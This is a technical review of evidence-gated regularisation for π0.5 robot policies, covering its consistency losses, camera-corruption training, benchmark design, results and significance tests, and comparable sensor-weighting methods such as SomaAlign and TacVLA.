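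Yang and colleagues write that they normalise the scores across all sensors, but their formula covers only cameras. A touch sensor in contact and the best camera can therefore both have an evidence score of 1. The global gate also uses only camera scores, so it could switch off both consistency objectives when touch is the only sensor that can find the crack. Anyone reproducing the method would have to extend the gate to touch.

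### From evidence to weights

Each evidence score gives two weights, one for each consistency objective:

w_inv = max(0, (τ_low − E) / τ_low)

w_suff = max(0, (E − τ_high) / (1 − τ_high)).

The thresholds on the evidence score are τ_low = 0.2 and τ_high = 0.5. The invariance weight w_inv is 1 at a score of 0 and falls linearly to 0 at a score of 0.2. The sufficiency weight w_suff is 0 below a score of 0.5, then rises to 1 at a score of 1. Neither objective applies between 0.2 and 0.5, because it is unclear whether the policy should ignore the sensor or be able to rely on it alone.

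The table gives the scores and weights for the can and the bin.

| Camera | Can | Bin | Score | Evidence | Invariance weight | Sufficiency weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right wrist | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left wrist | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy should ignore the left wrist camera and be able to act on the right wrist camera alone. The regularisation also mildly pushes the policy to be able to act on the head camera alone.

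### The two losses

Both losses compare the policy's predictions for an intact and a corrupted version of the same recorded moment. Let v(o) be the flow-matching velocity for the intact observation. Let v(o₋ₘ) be the velocity after the program has corrupted only sensor m, and v(oₘ) the velocity after it has corrupted every camera and touch sensor except m. The invariance loss and the sufficiency loss are

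L_inv = Σ G · w_inv · ‖v(o) − v(o₋ₘ)‖²

L_suff = Σ G · w_suff · ‖v(o) − v(oₘ)‖²,

where the sums run over all moments and sensors. The full objective is

L = L_flow + 0.2 · L_inv + 0.1 · L_suff,

where L_flow is the ordinary flow-matching loss. In the example, corrupting the left wrist camera should not change the velocity, and any squared change costs 0.2 times its size. If only the right wrist camera is intact, the squared change costs 0.1 times its size. If only the head camera is intact, the factor is 0.025.

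The invariance loss can succeed in the two-sensor example, where the imitation loss fails because any weights that sum to 1 fit the demonstrations perfectly. Suppose sensor B is irrelevant, and corruption typically changes its reading by as much as z. The invariance loss then adds 0.2 · w_B² times the average of z², which is zero only when w_B is zero. With weights of 0.5 each, the added loss is 5% of the mean squared action.

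The penalty also continues to act after the imitation loss has stopped falling, whereas GAP has to act early. This matters because Yang and colleagues start from a π0.5 checkpoint that was trained on BEHAVIOR-1K tasks and may already have learned the shortcut.

If both sensors measure the target, the sufficiency loss applies to both, and no fixed weights can satisfy it. If corrupted sensors read zero, the best fixed weights are about 0.476 each, so the hand stops almost 5% short even when both sensors work. A policy that takes the larger reading avoids this shortfall and incurs no penalty. The sufficiency loss therefore favours policies that adjust their weights to the current readings.

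### Comparing velocities

In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), Huang, Wei and colleagues apply a similar penalty to π0.5. They compare velocities instead of finished actions because a finished action is the result of many small steps, and training would have to trace the error back through all of them. If two observations give the same velocity at every step, they lead to the same action from the same starting noise.

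The policy trained on images of each simulated state from two camera positions, both paired with the same demonstrated action, with a penalty on the difference between the velocities it output for the two images. It received no wrist images. On LIBERO tasks with a displaced camera, it succeeded in 87.2% of runs, compared with 79.8% after training on the same images without the penalty. On a real robot with cameras in new places, successes rose from 48 to 67 out of 90.

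When the researchers shuffled the pairs, so that the penalty compared velocities from different states, the success rate in simulation fell to 25.8%. The benefit therefore depends on comparing observations that require the same action, not on making the policy less responsive in general.

The two velocities also have to use the same noise ω and flow time τ. If the action is a single number a, the correct velocity is a − ω. With separate draws ω and ω′, the velocities differ by ω′ − ω even if the policy ignores the corrupted camera. The average squared difference is 2, and training can reduce it only by making the network respond less to its noisy input, which it needs to generate actions. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result in their paper on world action models. Yang and colleagues' formulas leave out ω and τ, so it is unclear whether the two predictions share them.

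### What the program erases

The program corrupts an image by placing two to five rectangles of random noise over it, which together are meant to cover between 30% and 80% of the image. It chooses new rectangles for each camera and still marks the corrupted images as valid, so the network receives no separate signal that the images are corrupted.

This corruption is milder than losing a camera. On average, about 45% of a corrupted image stays uncovered, so a small object in it remains visible roughly half the time. When only the right wrist camera is supposed to be intact, the policy may still locate the can in the head image. It can then reduce the sufficiency loss by making better use of the uncovered part of that image, without learning to rely on the wrist camera alone.

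Rectangles of noise also differ from the disturbances that a robot meets, such as a toy on the floor or a frozen camera. The invariance loss penalises the driving policy for reacting to noise over the floor, but experiments are needed to determine whether the policy learns to ignore both the noise and a toy.

### Two extra passes

With three cameras, computing both losses in full takes six extra passes through the network per recorded moment, three for each loss. Yang and colleagues reduce this to two by picking one sensor at random for each loss.

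For the sufficiency loss, let W be the sum of the sufficiency weights. The program picks sensor m with probability w_suff/W, computes the squared difference for that sensor only, and multiplies it by W. In the example, W is 1.25, so the program picks the head camera with probability 0.2 and the right wrist camera with probability 0.8.

Suppose the squared difference is 4 for the head camera and 1 for the right wrist camera. The full loss is 0.25 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 2. The program picks the head camera with probability 0.2, which gives an estimate of 1.25 × 4 = 5, and the wrist camera with probability 0.8, which gives 1.25 × 1 = 1.25. The average estimate is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2, the same as the full loss.

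A single estimate can be far off, but the errors tend to cancel over many samples. The invariance loss works the same way, with its own weights. If all of a moment's weights are zero, the program picks any sensor and multiplies the result by W = 0, which removes it. Each training step therefore needs three passes, however many sensors the robot has.

### Published settings

Yang and colleagues used the same settings in all their simulation runs.

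| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Strength of the invariance loss | 0.2 |
| Strength of the sufficiency loss | 0.1 |
| Evidence below which invariance applies (τ_low) | 0.2 |
| Evidence above which sufficiency applies (τ_high) | 0.5 |
| Weight of interaction objects (α) | 0.3 |
| Focal area needed to count interaction objects | 0.001 |
| Highest camera score needed to apply either loss | 0.001 |
| Training steps | 50,000 |
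| Batch size | 288 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.000025 |
| Actions per chunk | 32 |

They froze the original weights and trained only LoRA matrices, on two NVIDIA B200 processors. The learning rate rose over the first 1,000 steps and then fell gradually to zero.

The strengths of 0.2 and 0.1 are hard to transfer to another program because their effect depends on how the program averages each loss. In Huang and colleagues' program, the imitation loss averages over 32 action values, 25 of which are padding, while the consistency penalty averages over only the 7 real ones. Their strength of 0.1 is therefore equivalent to about 0.46 in a program that averages both losses over only the real values. In early runs, success on displaced cameras was about 81% at strengths of 0.05 and 0.1, but fell to 74% at 0.2 and 68% at 0.5. Too strong a penalty can evidently do harm even when both images show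 the same state.

### When the best camera does not show enough

EGR divides each score by the highest one, so the top-scoring camera always gets full sufficiency weight when the global gate is open, even if it shows far too little for the policy to act on it alone.

Suppose the robot has picked up the can and is carrying it to the bin. The can is now close to the right wrist camera and fills 30% of its image, but the bin is outside that camera's view. The head camera's view hasn't changed, so its score is still 0.05, but its evidence score has fallen to 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17, because the wrist camera's score has risen. The wrist camera gets a sufficiency weight of 1, and the head camera gets an invariance weight of about 0.17. EGR then trains the policy to act on a view of the can alone and, to a lesser degree, to ignore the only camera that shows the bin.

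This is probably the wrong way round, since π0.5 usually failed in Suh and colleagues' tests when the scene camera froze after the grasp.

The earlier calculation for consistency objectives, with the bin either 10 cm or 30 cm away, gives a rough estimate of the error these losses cause. A sufficiency loss of strength 0.1 makes the hand stop at 10.9 cm or 29.1 cm, even when every camera works. If the invariance loss also hides the bin, the error grows from 0.9 cm to about 1.2 cm. The real error would probably be smaller, since random erasing often leaves the bin visible.

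This calculation assumes that training can change both the intact and the corrupted prediction. If the program instead treats the intact prediction as a fixed target, training changes only the corrupted prediction, and the error disappears from the calculation. Yang and colleagues do not say which version they use.

Huang and colleagues derived and tested a similar effect for two camera views with different correct outputs, such as the next image from each camera. If training supervises both outputs and also penalises their difference with strength λ, the difference shrinks to 1/(1 + 4λ) of its correct size. For λ of 0.1, 0.5 and 2, the formula gives 0.714, 0.333 and 0.111, and a small network trained on artificial data gave 0.715, 0.337 and 0.116. Huang and colleagues therefore apply their penalty only to outputs that should be the same in both views, and require both views to show what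 the task needs.

An absolute test of whether a camera shows enough would address this objection. The global gate is the only absolute test in EGR, and it requires just 0.1% of the image, or about 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Neither loss applies if the can covers slightly less than this in every image, but if it covers slightly more in one image, that camera immediately gets full sufficiency weight.

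The global gate can also stay closed in the driving example that motivates the method. At a distance of about 1.4 m, a drinks can 12 cm tall and 6.6 cm wide covers 0.1% of a square image with a 90-degree field of view. If the robot is driving towards a can 3 m away, the can covers less than this, so the gate is closed and nothing penalises the policy for reacting to the floor in the wrist images. A larger target, such as a shelf, would keep the gate open from much farther away.

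### Visible area and useful information

A camera can show a large part of the object without showing the part that matters. To open a drawer, a robot has to find the handle, but if the annotation lists the whole drawer as the focal object, a camera with a close view of the blank front scores highest. Similarly, if a can fills the entire image, there may be no visible edge from which to judge its position.

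A view can also hide the important part of an object. In Huang and colleagues' real-robot tests, a policy given consistency training still failed in 16 of 30 attempts to take headphones off a stand when the camera was in a new place. Failures clustered around the final alignment of gripper and headphones, where the new views hid the thin band. Huang and colleagues note that consistency between views cannot recover information missing from the image.

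Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores work only when people can specify the relevant signals in advance. They say the useful signals for turning an object within the hand, for example, would have to be learned, and they suggest learning the evidence from data in future work. They also acknowledge that their simulated benchmark covers only 12 of the 50 tasks in BEHAVIOR-1K.

An engineer could fairly easily replace the scores with a better measure of relevance without changing the two losses, which need only a number between 0 and 1 for each sensor. The current scores come from labelled objects, so they do not pick up coincidences from the demonstrations, as learned attention can. The labels can still be wrong, but an engineer can inspect and correct them.

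### Arm position remains untouched

EGR gives evidence scores only to cameras and touch sensors, and it corrupts only images. The policy therefore still receives the arm's position and the instruction even when EGR is meant to leave only one sensor intact.

This leaves the policy another way to lower the sufficiency loss. When noise covers the pen in most of the images, the policy can match the prediction it makes without the noise by relying more on the arm's position, as Malili's policies did with noisy object readings. EGR could therefore strengthen the shortcut from the pen task.

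For the same reason, the policy could become more likely to copy. Black and colleagues include the speed of the robot's base in the state they give π0.5. While the robot drives steadily, its current speed predicts the next command well, and this information remains available when the cameras are corrupted. A policy could therefore pass the test of acting on one camera by continuing at the same speed.

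On a two-armed robot, the other arm's joint readings also remain intact, so the losses do not stop a policy from using them as a timing cue.

Adding arm position to the scheme would require a score for it, which can't be computed from visible area. If the score were always 0, the policy would be trained to ignore arm position, which would be harmful in a task such as pushing behind the wall. A score of 1 would train the policy to act on arm position alone, which would teach it the shortcut directly.

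## Evidence-gated regularisation: what the tests show

Yang and colleagues tested EGR in a household simulation and on two real robots. EGR made π0.5 much more reliable when part of a camera's image was missing, but the tests do not show how much of the gain comes from the evidence scores.

### From 118 segments to 47

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) introduced 1,000 simulated household activities and reported that even one was extremely hard for the methods of the time. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the robot as having a base that drives in any direction, a jointed torso, two arms, and cameras on its head and each wrist.

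In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition on 50 of these activities, the winning team completed 12.4% of the test runs. The runner-up completed 11.4% with a set of π0.5 policies described in *Openpi Comet* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Yang and colleagues started EGR from one of the runner-up's checkpoints. They tested it on short segments of the activities, because policies that rarely finish a whole activity are hard to compare.

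They took 12 activities and dropped one with a truncated annotation. The other 11 gave 118 candidate segments, which three filters reduced to 47.

| Stage | Navigation | Manipulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 39 | 79 | 118 |
| A camera shows the focal object in at least 80% of moments | 25 | 78 | 103 |
| Head camera useful | 25 | 74 | 99 |
| Required number of useless wrist cameras | 11 | 36 | 47 |

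The first filter uses EGR's global gate. For the other two, a camera counts as useless if its evidence score is below 0.01 in at least 75% of the segment, and as useful otherwise. Manipulation segments must have exactly one useless wrist camera, and navigation segments must have at least one.

The first filter removed 14 of the 39 navigation segments. In those 14, the gate is closed more than a fifth of the time, and while it is closed, EGR adds nothing to ordinary training. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the drives on which EGR has the least effect, such as those towards a small, distant object.

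A camera's evidence score only has to reach 0.01 in just over a quarter of the segment for the camera to count as useful, even if the object is out of its view the rest of the time.

The researchers replayed the first recorded demonstration of each activity in the simulator and saved the simulator's full state at the start of every segment. Each policy then made 20 attempts from each saved state. The checkpoint's training data probably included the same demonstrations, so the tests measure robustness to missing image content in familiar rooms.

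### Which cameras the tests corrupt

For manipulation, Yang and colleagues compared three conditions: all cameras intact, the useless wrist camera corrupted, and only one useful camera intact. The head camera and the other wrist camera both count as useful in these segments, and they do not say which one they kept.

Navigation has one corrupted condition, in which only the head camera stays intact. Yang and colleagues describe both wrist cameras as useless there, but their filter requires only one of them to be useless. The test may therefore also remove a useful view in some segments.

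The corruption adds one to three black rectangles, with a combined area of 30% to 70% of the image, near its centre. EGR's training also uses rectangles, but fills them with noise and places them anywhere.

The researchers compared EGR with plain π0.5 and with π0.5 trained with random sensor dropout, which replaced the vectors of randomly chosen sensors during training.

### Success in simulation

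The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over 36 manipulation segments and 11 navigation segments.

| Condition | Plain π0.5 | Random dropout | EGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, all intact | 12.5 | 7.5 | 16.4 |
| Manipulation, useless camera corrupted | 9.4 | 6.8 | 16.5 |
| Manipulation, one useful camera left | 2.8 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Navigation, all intact | 42.3 | 40.0 | 40.9 |
| Navigation, only head camera left | 15.5 | 15.5 | 37.3 |

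With EGR, corrupting the useless camera made no difference to manipulation and little to navigation. Under the same corruption, plain π0.5 lost a quarter of its manipulation successes and almost two thirds of its navigation successes. EGR removed most of the sensitivity to irrelevant input that these tests can detect.

EGR helped much less with single-sensor insufficiency. With one useful camera left, it more than doubled the success rate but still failed 94% of the time. Plain π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 720 attempts, and its standard error equals its mean (2.78 percentage points), which is possible only if all 20 successes came from one segment. It therefore completed that segment in all 20 attempts and never completed the other 35. EGR succeeded 44 times, so at least 24 of its successes came from those 35 segments.

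We cannot tell from these low rates whether the policies failed to use the remaining camera or whether that camera showed too little for the task. Blackout training made GR00T succeed in most runs without wrist images, so its remaining input was sufficient, but no policy in the BEHAVIOR-1K test came close to that success rate.

The tests also measured partial progress. With one useful camera left, the arm touched the right object in 30% of attempts with EGR and 23% with plain π0.5, and its closest distance to the object averaged 37 cm with EGR and 45 cm without. With all cameras intact, EGR touched the object slightly less often than plain π0.5 (50% against 53%). If EGR's higher success rate with all cameras is real, the improvement must come after the hand has reached the object.

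Random dropout lowered intact manipulation from 12.5% to 7.5% and gave no protection. Shikada and colleagues saw a similar loss on a real robot, but Suh and colleagues' blackout training, which also removed images at random, caused none. Yang and colleagues do not report how often their version dropped a sensor, so better tuning might have improved its results.

### Which gains could be chance

All 20 attempts at a segment start from the same state, so they provide little evidence about other situations. Yang and colleagues therefore treat each segment as one observation. They use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the segments by the size of the difference between two policies and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. The table gives p-values for the comparisons of EGR's success rate with those of the two alternatives.

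| Condition | Against plain π0.5 | Against random dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, all intact | 0.065 | 0.0003 |
| Manipulation, useless camera corrupted | 0.0055 | 0.0002 |
| Manipulation, one useful camera left | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Navigation, all intact | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Navigation, only head camera left | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Both manipulation gains under corruption are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the gain over plain π0.5 with all cameras intact is not. The tests are one-sided, meaning they test only for an improvement. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, which would leave both gains under corruption significant and raise the p-value for the gain with intact cameras to about 0.13. Yang and colleagues suggest that EGR helps the policy learn more relevant features even with intact cameras, but the evidence for that is weak.

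The navigation gain is large, but EGR did better than plain π0.5 in only four of the 11 segments and had the same success rate in the other seven. If each of those four were equally likely to favour either policy, all four would favour EGR with probability (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625. This is the lowest p-value the test can give when only four segments differ, so the result could not have been significant at the 0.05 level.

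Across those four segments, EGR succeeded 48 more times, an average of 12 more per 20 attempts. Chance variation between attempts is unlikely to explain a gap this large. It is much less certain that EGR would help as often on other routes.

None of these tests measures variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues report no results for repeated training, and two policies trained by the same method can differ in success rate.

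### Lower error ratios and higher errors

Running a policy in this simulator is slow. Qu and colleagues report that evaluating a single activity could take from an hour to nearly a day. Yang and colleagues therefore also built a faster test, which feeds recorded observations to the policy and never moves the robot. It measures the mean squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's, once with intact images and once with corrupted ones:

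increase = error with corrupted images − error with intact images.

The navigation error covers only base movements, and the manipulation error covers only torso and arm movements. The table gives the intact error, the corrupted error and the percentage increase from the first to the second, calculated from unrounded values.

| Policy | Navigation, only head camera left | Manipulation, useless camera corrupted | Manipulation, one useful camera left |
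|---|---|---|---|
| Plain π0.5 | 0.0616 → 0.0809 (+31%) | 0.0020 → 0.0022 (+13%) | 0.0020 → 0.0052 (+159%) |
| Random dropout | 0.0853 → 0.1172 (+37%) | 0.0024 → 0.0026 (+11%) | 0.0024 → 0.0056 (+138%) |
| EGR | 0.0780 → 0.0903 (+16%) | 0.0023 → 0.0024 (+5%) | 0.0023 → 0.0051 (+122%) |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the percentages, which are lowest for EGR in every column. But a higher starting error also lowers the percentage, and EGR started with a higher error than plain π0.5 in both navigation and manipulation.

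In navigation, corruption raised error by 0.0193 for plain π0.5 and by 0.0123 for EGR. These increases are 31% and 16% of each policy's own starting error, but EGR's starting error was higher, which lowers its percentage. Measured against plain π0.5's starting error of 0.0616, EGR's increase would be 20%. About three quarters of the difference between 31% and 16% therefore comes from EGR's smaller increase in error, and the rest comes from its higher starting error. For manipulation with one useful camera left, EGR's higher starting error accounts for roughly half of the corresponding difference.

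EGR's smaller reaction is fairly well supported. Yang and colleagues tested the significance of the absolute increases, which do not depend on the starting error in this way. EGR's increases were significantly smaller than plain π0.5's in all three comparisons (p between 0.018 and 0.040).

In navigation with corrupted wrist cameras, EGR's actions were still farther from the demonstrator's than those of plain π0.5 (an error of 0.090 against 0.081), but EGR succeeded more than twice as often. Guo and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between flow-matching loss and success in a pilot study (r = −0.95), but the navigation results show that a policy with a higher action error can still succeed more often.

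For example, suppose the correct command is always to drive forward at speed 1. One policy always drives at 0.7, so its mean squared error is 0.09. Another drives at the correct speed in 92 of 100 recorded moments and commands a stop in the other 8, so its error is 0.08. The slow policy reaches its destination late, but the more accurate one may never arrive, because once it stops, its cameras keep showing the scene that made it stop. Copying policies show the same mismatch between error on recordings and success on the road.

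### A two-armed robot and a robot with touch

The real-robot tests compare EGR only with plain π0.5. One robot has two Kinova arms and three cameras, of which two were useful. It attempted three short tasks and one longer task, stacking bowls. The other robot is a single MELFA ASSISTA arm with a camera and two GelSight touch sensors, and only the right-hand touch sensor was useful. It had to find a serial code on a pencil and a crack in a board by touch.

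Each policy attempted each task 10 times in each condition. In the distractor condition, the researchers placed an unfamiliar object in the camera's view. The p-values come from a two-sided Fisher's exact test, which compares two success counts.

| Robot and condition | Plain π0.5 | EGR | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, all intact | 28/40 | 32/40 | 0.44 |
| Two arms, useless camera corrupted | 21/40 | 36/40 | 0.0004 |
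| Two arms, one useful camera left | 10/40 | 29/40 | below 0.0001 |
| Two arms, distractor | 12/40 | 34/40 | below 0.0001 |
| Touch, all intact | 18/20 | 17/20 | 1.00 |
| Touch, only the useful sensor left | 8/20 | 18/20 | 0.002 |
| Touch, distractor | 11/20 | 14/20 | 0.51 |

The tests on the two-armed robot provide the strongest evidence for EGR. Fisher's test pools the four tasks as if they were equally difficult, although they were not. But with 10 attempts per task, two tasks could account for at most 20 of the 22 additional successes with distractors, so at least three of the four must have improved.

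These results also suggest that training on patches of noise carries over to real objects. On the two-armed robot, EGR did almost as well with distractors as with a corrupted useless camera.

Yang and colleagues do not specify which cameras saw the distractors. A distractor that appears only in a useless camera's view directly tests nuisance sensitivity. One that appears in a useful camera's view tests whether the policy can pick out the target beside an unfamiliar object, and it may also hide part of the target.

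With one useful camera left, EGR succeeded in 73% of attempts on the two-armed robot, compared with 6% in the simulation. The remaining camera must usually have shown enough for these tasks, so many of plain π0.5's 30 failures were probably cases of single-sensor insufficiency. The same reasoning applies to the touch robot, where EGR succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts with only the right touch sensor intact.

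The touch robot's distractor result does not show a gain. Yang and colleagues call it "underpowered rather than absent", but two equally good policies could also easily produce 11 and 14 successes out of 20. If the true success rates were 55% and 70%, each policy would need about 160 attempts for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What the comparisons cannot separate

EGR adds three things to ordinary training: partly erased images, a penalty for acting differently on them, and weights that determine which penalty applies to which sensor. Yang and colleagues did not test the erased images and penalties without the evidence weights, or either penalty alone. Random dropout is a poor substitute for these controls because it removes sensors differently and has no consistency penalty.

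Training that treats all inputs alike can also improve robustness, as it did in Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA. When they removed parts of their method one at a time, average success under disturbances fell from 76.6% to 71.7% without the training on disturbed actions, and to 64.8% without the training on disturbed inputs. Those experiments used LIBERO and different disturbances from EGR's tests, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable, but they show that testing components separately can reveal how much each contributes.

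EGR's training and the simulated test both use rectangles, which also favours EGR. EGR was trained on partly erased images, whereas plain π0.5 was not, and the dropout policy was trained on missing vectors. EGR's simulated results may therefore depend on how closely the test resembles the training, as the results of blackout training did. The robot tests avoid this problem by using physical distractors, but they include no dropout policy for comparison.

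Another weakness is that the same evidence score determines which cameras are ignored in training and which are labelled useless in the test, so any error in the score affects both. Success rates provide a partial check. EGR did as well with the useless camera corrupted as with all cameras intact, and at least as well as plain π0.5 in either case, so ignoring those cameras seems to have done little harm. This check covers only the segments that passed the filters, so it does not show how EGR behaves when the score fails to clearly distinguish the wrist cameras, as in 38 of the 74 manipulation segments that reached the last filter.

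The amount of training may also differ. Yang and colleagues state that all methods used the same architecture and training data, but they report a training schedule (50,000 steps) only for EGR. If plain π0.5 was the original checkpoint without further training, some of the difference in results could come from the extra steps. For the real robots, they report neither the number of demonstrations nor the training settings.

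"One useful camera left" is also slightly misleading, because the policy still receives the arm's position in every condition. Qu and colleagues found that removing arm position from π0.5's inputs lowered its success at switching on a radio from 30% to zero, so policies trained on this data can rely on it heavily. These tests therefore cannot show how much EGR relies on arm position instead of the remaining camera.

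### An experiment that would isolate the weighting

Researchers could find out what the evidence scores contribute by training five policies from the same checkpoint, on the same demonstrations and for the same number of steps.

| Version | Erased images | Consistency penalties | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | no | no | none |
| Erased images only | yes | no | none |
| Equal weights | yes | yes | the same for every camera |
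| Shuffled weights | yes | yes | EGR's weights, given to cameras at random |
| EGR | yes | yes | from the evidence scores |

The version with erased images only would learn the demonstrated action from those images, as in ordinary data augmentation. If it performed as well as EGR, neither the penalties nor the scores would be needed. Shuffling the weights would be the closest control for the scores, because the penalties would have the same total strength as in EGR at every moment but would no longer depend on what each camera shows.

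The two-sensor example predicts that the weighting should matter. Suppose sensor A measures the target and irrelevant sensor B agrees with it in every demonstration. If an invariance penalty of strength 0.2 applies to both, and corruption typically changes a reading by as much as z, the loss is proportional to

(1 − w_A − w_B)² + 0.2 · (w_A² + w_B²).

When the penalty applies equally to A and B, the minimum is at w_A = w_B = 1/2.2, or about 0.45. The policy still relies on both sensors equally, and the hand stops about 9% short. If the penalty applies only to B, the minimum is at (1, 0), which is the correct solution. Equal penalties can make the policy respond less to all its inputs, but they don't make it rely more on A than on B.

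Real networks may behave differently, because they can learn to recognise an erased region and use the other camera instead. Equal weights, which need no object labels, could then do nearly as well as EGR.

The five policies would each need several training runs and a test with disturbances that none of them was trained on, such as a frozen image or a real object in front of one camera. The labels should come from a source other than the evidence score, such as a comparison of success rates between policies trained with and without a given camera.

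A larger test set would also help, especially for navigation. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge has 100 activities with 200 demonstrations each. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) mentions another benchmark, Behavior-Skill, that starts robots from intermediate states and covers 34 skill categories. Either could supply segments chosen without using EGR's own score. No independent replication or follow-up of EGR appears to have been published.

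## Other ways to judge what a sensor is worth

EGR scores each camera by the visible area of objects that a person has listed. Other methods estimate a sensor's worth from contact, the demonstrator's gaze, the imitation loss, the policy's reactions, or how easily a network can reconstruct the sensor's readings. Some estimates affect only training, while methods use others at run time to select which readings the network receives or to alter the command sent to the arm.

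### Signals that are easy to rebuild

*SomaAlign* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method most similar to EGR. It also computes a number from 0 to 1 for each sensor and uses it to set the strength of a training term. The researchers worked with soft grippers, whose air-driven fingers bend around an object. Touch and motion sensors on such fingers pick up vibrations that hardly affect a camera, so the researchers wanted training to rely on some sensors more than others. They recorded 1,000 grasps of 100 everyday objects while a motorised rod slowly pulled each object out of the fingers.

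To score a sensor, a program hides between 30% and 70% of each reading, depending on the sensor, and a network learns to fill in the hidden values. The sensor's reliability is

r = 1 − L / L_max,

where L is the network's mean squared error on the hidden values and L_max is the highest error it has had so far.

These scores control how training aligns the sensors' features. For each pair of sensors, a contrastive loss makes features recorded at the same moment more similar and features from different moments less similar. A setting called the temperature determines how much the loss concentrates on the wrong matches that look most like the right one, and a lower temperature means more concentration. For sensors 1 and 2, the program computes

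R = w · (r₁ + r₂) / 2

temperature = 0.3 · e^(−κR).

The coefficient κ starts at 1 and changes during training. The researchers set w by hand to 0.8 for an image paired with a text description of the grasp, and to 0.5 for every other pair. If every sensor had a reliability of 0.9, the temperature would start at about 0.15 for an image and text, and 0.19 for touch and motion.

The main test measured how often a method, given a reading from one sensor, ranked the matching reading from another sensor first among 500 test samples. SomaAlign did so in 63% of cases, compared with 42% and 45% for two methods with a fixed temperature. With strong noise added to the touch readings, SomaAlign kept 75% of its accuracy, and the other two kept 70% and 71%.

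The reliability scores may contribute little to this result. SomaAlign has a further training stage that does not use them, and without that stage it ranked the right match first in only 23% of cases. That is well below the simpler methods, although this version also received less training. When the researchers kept the reliability scores but set w to 1 for every pair, accuracy fell to 45%, compared with 48% when every pair had the same reliability. The scores therefore did no better than equal treatment until the researchers added their own judgement about which pairs belong together. A version with only the hand-set weights would show whether the scores add anything.

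A signal can be easy to rebuild without being relevant. If a camera sends only black images, then once the network has learned to output black, L is zero and the camera's reliability is 1. A wrist camera that shows plain floor would also score well, while the touch readings may be hardest to fill in just as an object starts to slip, when the robot needs them most.

The scale is also sensitive to outliers, because one unusually bad batch raises L_max permanently. If a network's error falls from 1 to 0.1, the reliability is 0.9, but if a single early batch had an error of 10, the same final error gives a reliability of 0.99.

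Wang and colleagues describe the score as a proxy for how stable a sensor is, not a measurement of its noise. They did not train a control policy, but in their closest experiment they predicted whether a grasp would succeed. With three readings, taken before the grasp, after the gripper had closed and at the end of the lift, their features gave 95% accuracy, compared with 90% and 91% for the simpler methods. With only the two readings from before the lift, when a controller could still correct the grasp, their features gave 84%, compared with 84% and 86%.

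*TacInno* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Much of a touch sensor's signal can be predicted from the camera images and the robot's actions. For example, the sensor's soft surface always deforms when the gripper closes. The policy therefore learns to predict only the part of the future touch signal that images and actions cannot explain. It succeeded in 87.5% of attempts on six simulated tasks and 70.5% on four real ones, about 10 percentage points more than the best competing policy with touch.

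The two principles can agree about a sensor because they involve different kinds of prediction. SomaAlign rebuilds part of a reading from the rest, while TacInno predicts touch from other sources. A steady pressure pattern caused by a hidden edge is easy to complete from the rest of the reading but impossible to predict from camera images. Neither kind of prediction measures relevance to the task, however, since random noise in a touch sensor is also impossible to predict from the cameras.

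Judging a sensor by how much information it delivers has a similar weakness. Researchers weighted the sensors of a door-opening robot by information rate as early as 2022. The term usually means the number of bits a signal delivers per second. A wrist camera passing over a patterned floor delivers many bits, and a contact switch that closes once delivers one, but the robot may need only the switch.

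### Contact and gaze

A designer who knows when a sensor matters can write that down as a rule. *TacVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule to add touch to π0.5. The robot has a front camera, a wrist camera and a grid of 120 pressure sensors on one finger. The program registers contact when more than a fixed number of these sensors exceed a pressure threshold. Without contact, it sets the touch vectors to zero and excludes them from attention, so touch cannot influence the action. EGR also uses contact to score touch, but only to weight its training losses.

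The robot had to take apart four objects that lock together in different ways and retrieve an object from a box whose interior was hidden from the front camera. The researchers recorded 50 demonstrations of each task and trained a separate policy for each. The table gives successful attempts.

| Task | π0.5 without touch | Touch always available | Touch only during contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking objects apart | 51/80 | 57/80 | 67/80 |
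| Picking from a box | 2/20 | 8/20 | 14/20 |

Neither row alone is convincing evidence that the rule improves on touch that is always available, because each difference could arise by chance about one time in ten. When the rows are pooled, the totals are 81 out of 100 with the rule and 65 out of 100 with touch always available, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02).

With the front camera blocked, the policy without touch took objects apart in 30% of attempts. The policy that always received touch data did so in about 38%, and the policy with the contact rule in about 63%. Touch therefore did little to make up for the blocked camera unless the rule controlled when the policy received it.

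Zhang and colleagues say the rule helps because touch readings interfere with vision before contact. But since the rule includes touch vectors only during contact, their presence also signals whether the finger is touching anything. A policy without the rule has to learn to detect contact from 120 pressure values and 50 demonstrations. Adding a simple contact signal to that policy would separate the two explanations.

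The rule can fail in ways its designer could only partly foresee. Pressing on a soft sponge may never reach the threshold, and touching the wall of the box counts as contact just as touching the object does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an on/off rule does not allow gradual weighting. The rule also does not cover the cameras, so the policy remains as vulnerable to a misleading image as π0.5.

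Gaze can provide a person's judgement without a rule. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked on a screen while they played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. For each frame, a program draws a bright spot where the person looked, adds fainter spots for where they looked just before and after, and scales the result to a mask g with values from 0 to 1. Later gaze is useful because people often look at an object shortly before they have to act on it.

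The training loss is

imitation loss + λ · (mean squared difference between the activation map and g).

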